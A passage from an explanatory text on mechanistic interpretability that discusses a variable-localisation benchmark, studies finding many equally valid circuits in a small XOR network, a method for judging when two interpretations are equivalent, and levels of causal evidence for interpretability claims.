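The benchmark's other track tests whether researchers can find a variable from a proposed algorithm inside a model. One such algorithm for addition carries a one when the last digits add up to 10 or more. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If we patch the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. As in the Alpaca study, the score is how often such predictions are right.

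Distributed alignment search, the method behind the Alpaca result, did best overall. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary entries of the model's vectors. For the carry in Llama, the best layer scored 65% with distributed alignment search, 58% with ordinary entries and 55% with features. Variables in multiple-choice questions were much easier to find, scoring up to 100% for the answer and 84% for its position in the list. The carry may be hard to find because Llama adds in another way, perhaps with parallel paths like Haiku's.

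According to Arad and colleagues, one team in the competition later made significant gains in this track, partly by using non-linear alignments. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason to treat these gains with caution, since a flexible alignment can do some of the computation itself. The hidden test prompts help guard against this, because an alignment that only fits its training examples should fail on them.

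### Many perfect circuits in one small network

A better score doesn't guarantee that there is only one good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

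They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates that matched the values of its neurons. There was an average of about 536 such interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. These can describe quite different calculations. For example, both of these formulas give XOR:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

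They also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca. They proposed two algorithms and, for each, searched for neurons whose values, when swapped, changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. So interventions can also fail to single out one algorithm.

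As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce it noticeably further. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These numbers may not apply to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so even with the noise Méloux and colleagues added, little distinguishes one explanation from another. They accept that the problem could be smaller in real models, but think someone would have to show this. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

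Their circuit test was also fairly weak, since it only checked whether a circuit works alone. If a network has two parts that can each produce the output, like an OR pair, a circuit with either part passes. Both circuits are real, but it would be a mistake to present one of them as the whole mechanism. Many such circuits would fail tests that remove the circuit from the network, or that restore other parts adversarially as in the princess example. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation should justify leaving out the remaining parts.

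### When two explanations are the same

Some of these explanations may differ only in unimportant details, so we need a way to decide when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this to compare two networks without first working out what either one does:

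1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit. These changes shouldn't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the first network's representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. Then do the same starting from the second network.
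3. Repeat this n times and count how often the network's own variant was at least as similar. If the count is t, the score is 1 − |t/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons, so t can be at most 2n. If a network's own variants are always more similar, t/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they are more similar only half the time, t/n is 1 and the score is 1, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the networks.

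Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different the algorithms are.

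They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the two-name task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in small and medium GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with nearly 3 billion parameters.

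But the method requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so any mistakes in the circuits it starts from carry over into its results. It also relies on similarity between representations, and the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows how hard it can be to infer a computation from similar representations. Sun and Toneva prove that, under certain conditions, representation similarity determines whether interpretations are equivalent. The modular addition networks would be a good test of how well this works in practice.

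### What the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often make stronger claims than their experiments support. They distinguish three levels of claim, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
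|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts. | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt. |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this prompt? | It would have done so in this case. | It would do so for other prompts. |

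Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. The evidence for a circuit is usually at the second level, because ablating the circuit changes the output on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that the circuit is the only one or that it works elsewhere. For example, many circuits from Rai and colleagues' variants passed on one set of prompts but failed on another set for the same task.

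Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because we can rerun a network on the same prompt with one value changed. Lindsey and colleagues did this to change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Their

 method is harder to apply to claims about concepts, where the view of Joshi and colleagues is more convincing. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, we would need to know which change in its activations amounts to recognising harm.

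They also recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if the tone and topic of the texts always change together, no analysis of those texts can separate a variable for tone from a variable for topic. To separate them, researchers need texts where only one of the two changes.

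Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets us predict or control what the network does. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, Marks and colleagues removed most of the gender bias from a classifier without showing that their description of the classifier was the only possible one.

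This reply works as long as the competing explanations agree about the effects of whatever we want to do. Suppose two circuits in a network can each produce a dangerous behaviour. An explanation that mentions only one may predict the network's outputs perfectly, but if an engineer relies on it and removes that circuit, the behaviour will continue. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a practical test doesn't show when the method will work elsewhere, and that answering that question requires causal assumptions.
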